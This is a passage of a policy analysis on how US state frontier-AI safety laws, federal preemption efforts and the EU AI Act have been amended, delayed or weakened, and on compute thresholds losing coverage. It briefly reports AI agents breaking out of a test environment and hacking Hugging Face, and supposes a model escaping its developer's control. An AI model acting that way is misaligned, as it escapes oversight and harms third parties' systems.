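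California's legislators removed a similar power from SB 53. An earlier version would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. Amendments struck this out and instead told the state's technology department to send the legislature recommendations every year, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An attorney general who opposes the law therefore cannot raise the computing-power threshold until the law covers nobody, but the same limit prevents a supportive one from lowering it when developers start to need less computing power.

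### Amendment and weak enforcement

New York weakened its law before it took effect, under the same governor who had signed it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also replaced a definition of "large frontier developer" based on computing power with California's revenue test, so fewer developers qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) had listed an annual independent audit among the duties. Skadden calls Illinois the first state to require such an audit, so New York apparently dropped that requirement too.

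New York made the changes through the ordinary legislative process, as a condition of the governor's approval. A statute is hard to amend against the wishes of the people who passed it, but New York's legislators and governor agreed on the changes. Colorado's legislature likewise voted in 2025 to delay the state's AI law, which covers discrimination by automated systems, before it took effect and while the governor who had signed it was still in office.

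Democrats have controlled the government in all three states for years, so none of the three frontier laws has yet faced a hostile legislature, and their survival so far is weak evidence that statutes last. There is some reason to expect Illinois's law to outlast a change of party, because SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Airia (2026), a company that sells AI governance software. California's bill had less support from the opposition. Both of its sponsors were Democrats, and the Senate's final vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

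California will have a new governor in January 2027, but the current pressure there is for stricter rules. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended baseline standards written by the state, mandatory independent testing and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also proposes authority to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. If legislators adopt these ideas, much of the technical detail will move from companies' frameworks into state standards, which later officials will be able to loosen.

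A statute's enforcement is easier to weaken than its text. A summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft explains that in Illinois only the attorney general can seek penalties, and private citizens cannot sue. California also relies on its attorney general, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Voters elect the attorney general in all three states, and a new one could decline to bring cases, much as federal agencies stopped enforcing rules they opposed. Illinois's audits may help because developers must publish a summary and a redacted report, so the public could learn about a violation even if the attorney general ignored it.

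A law can also miss an incident because of how legislators drafted it. When AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California officials said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's definition of a serious incident is also narrow in places. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A damaging hack that injures nobody would have to qualify under another part of the definition.

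### Federal preemption

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and an agency can sometimes do so by regulation if Congress has given it the power. A president cannot do so by executive order alone.

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband funding. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act days later, as the law firm Jones Walker notes.

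The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal attempt since then. It maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right about an executive order alone, but it overstates its case if it means that no agency could ever preempt a state law. Opponents of state laws can also sue on constitutional grounds, for example by arguing that a state is forcing companies to speak or regulating business in other states. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats a lawsuit over Colorado's AI law as the main test case. That law regulates decisions about individuals, so a ruling on it might not settle much about requirements to report on catastrophic risk.

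In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the most serious proposal in Congress, a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it would also write some existing federal AI programmes into law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

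The draft federal bill was 269 pages long and would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Illinois will require them once a year. Preemption could therefore suspend a state's requirements and still leave developers with stricter duties in some respects. But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed it or any other general preemption of state AI laws.

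The midterm elections make preemption without a strong federal standard less likely. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) predicts that the mixture of state laws will continue but that the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Trump can still veto what a Democratic Congress passes, so a federal law would probably require concessions from both sides, and giving up the state laws is an obvious one.

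Technical detail would not protect a state law from such a bargain, because Congress can preempt a whole category of laws in one clause, however complex they are. A state law's best protection is opposition to preemption from state officials and members of Congress.

### When a threshold ages

A law can also become ineffective without anyone trying to weaken it. The 10^26 threshold works only as long as dangerous models need that much computing power. As developers find more efficient methods, they can train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the amount needed for a given capability fell by two thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after that. The law would still be in force, but it would no longer cover new models with the abilities that had worried lawmakers.

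Some models that advanced the frontier already fall below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of these, with fewer operations than that. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders who relied on them may have assumed that SB 53 covered models that it does not.

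Whether these models fall below the line depends on which training the law counts. California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Kaplan's figure includes training after the first stage, according to a clarification on social media cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If the figure had left out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, some of these models might have been above the line, because this method now takes up a large share of training. New York took several key definitions from California, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes all three laws as substantially harmonised, so the count is probably much the same in each state.

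Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer. The definition, quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, covers anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, so a single model above the threshold is enough. A reply to backslashN's post argues that Anthropic's newest and largest models may well exceed 10^26, since Kaplan wrote only that "most" of the year's models did not.

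The law leaves a gap in the duties that apply to each model. A developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model, but not before it releases a model below the threshold. The definitions of serious incidents also refer to frontier models, so if a Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations escaped its developer's control, the law might not require a report even though the developer was covered. Some companies publish such reports voluntarily, but the statute does not provide that protection.

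One company's disclosure shows that efficient training can keep even frontier models below the threshold, though it does not establish how other developers train their models. Smaller companies can benefit from the same efficiency. California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation might then be necessary, according to the text reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).

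The department's first recommendations on the definitions are due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Under the law, the department must aim for definitions that are simpler to apply and that outsiders can verify. Computing power is a fairly simple measure to apply, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It is harder for outsiders to verify, as the mistaken public estimates of Claude's training show.

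Replacing the count of operations would not be easy. Kaplan's article responded to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies use pretraining loss to help decide when to slow down. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it captures efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. But it does not reflect what a model learns through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A statute that adopted pretraining loss could also become outdated.

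The revenue test will cover more companies as the industry grows and more developers pass $500 million a year, unless legislators change it. But the law would not apply at all to a developer with that much revenue if its models all stayed below 10^26 operations.

### The delay of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold that is easier to change. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend that number without a new law, though the European Parliament or the member states can object. It can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. In the example above, the model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations would still be covered after two years. However, a later Commission could also raise the threshold.

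The Act's other parts have been less stable, partly because of their complexity. Its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, were due to apply from August 2026. Companies needed detailed technical standards to know how to comply, but the European standards bodies did not finish them in time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a wider package to simplify digital rules, which it said would reduce burdens on business. Parliament and the member states amended the Act in 2026, postponing the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery by a year, to 2 August 2028.

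The amendment also extends some simplified requirements from small companies to somewhat larger ones. It adds at least one restriction, a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

All of this happened without a change of government. Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the Act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay. Right-wing gains in the 2024 European Parliament elections had shifted Europe's politics somewhat, but much of the pressure for the delay came from the missing standards and from companies and governments worried about competitiveness.

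The Act's duties for general-purpose models, the part closest to the American state laws, began on schedule in August 2025, and the amendment did not postpone them. They apply to far fewer companies than the high-risk duties do, and developers already had a voluntary code of practice that explained how to comply. The high-risk duties depended on technical detail that did not yet exist, and legislators were willing to wait for it.
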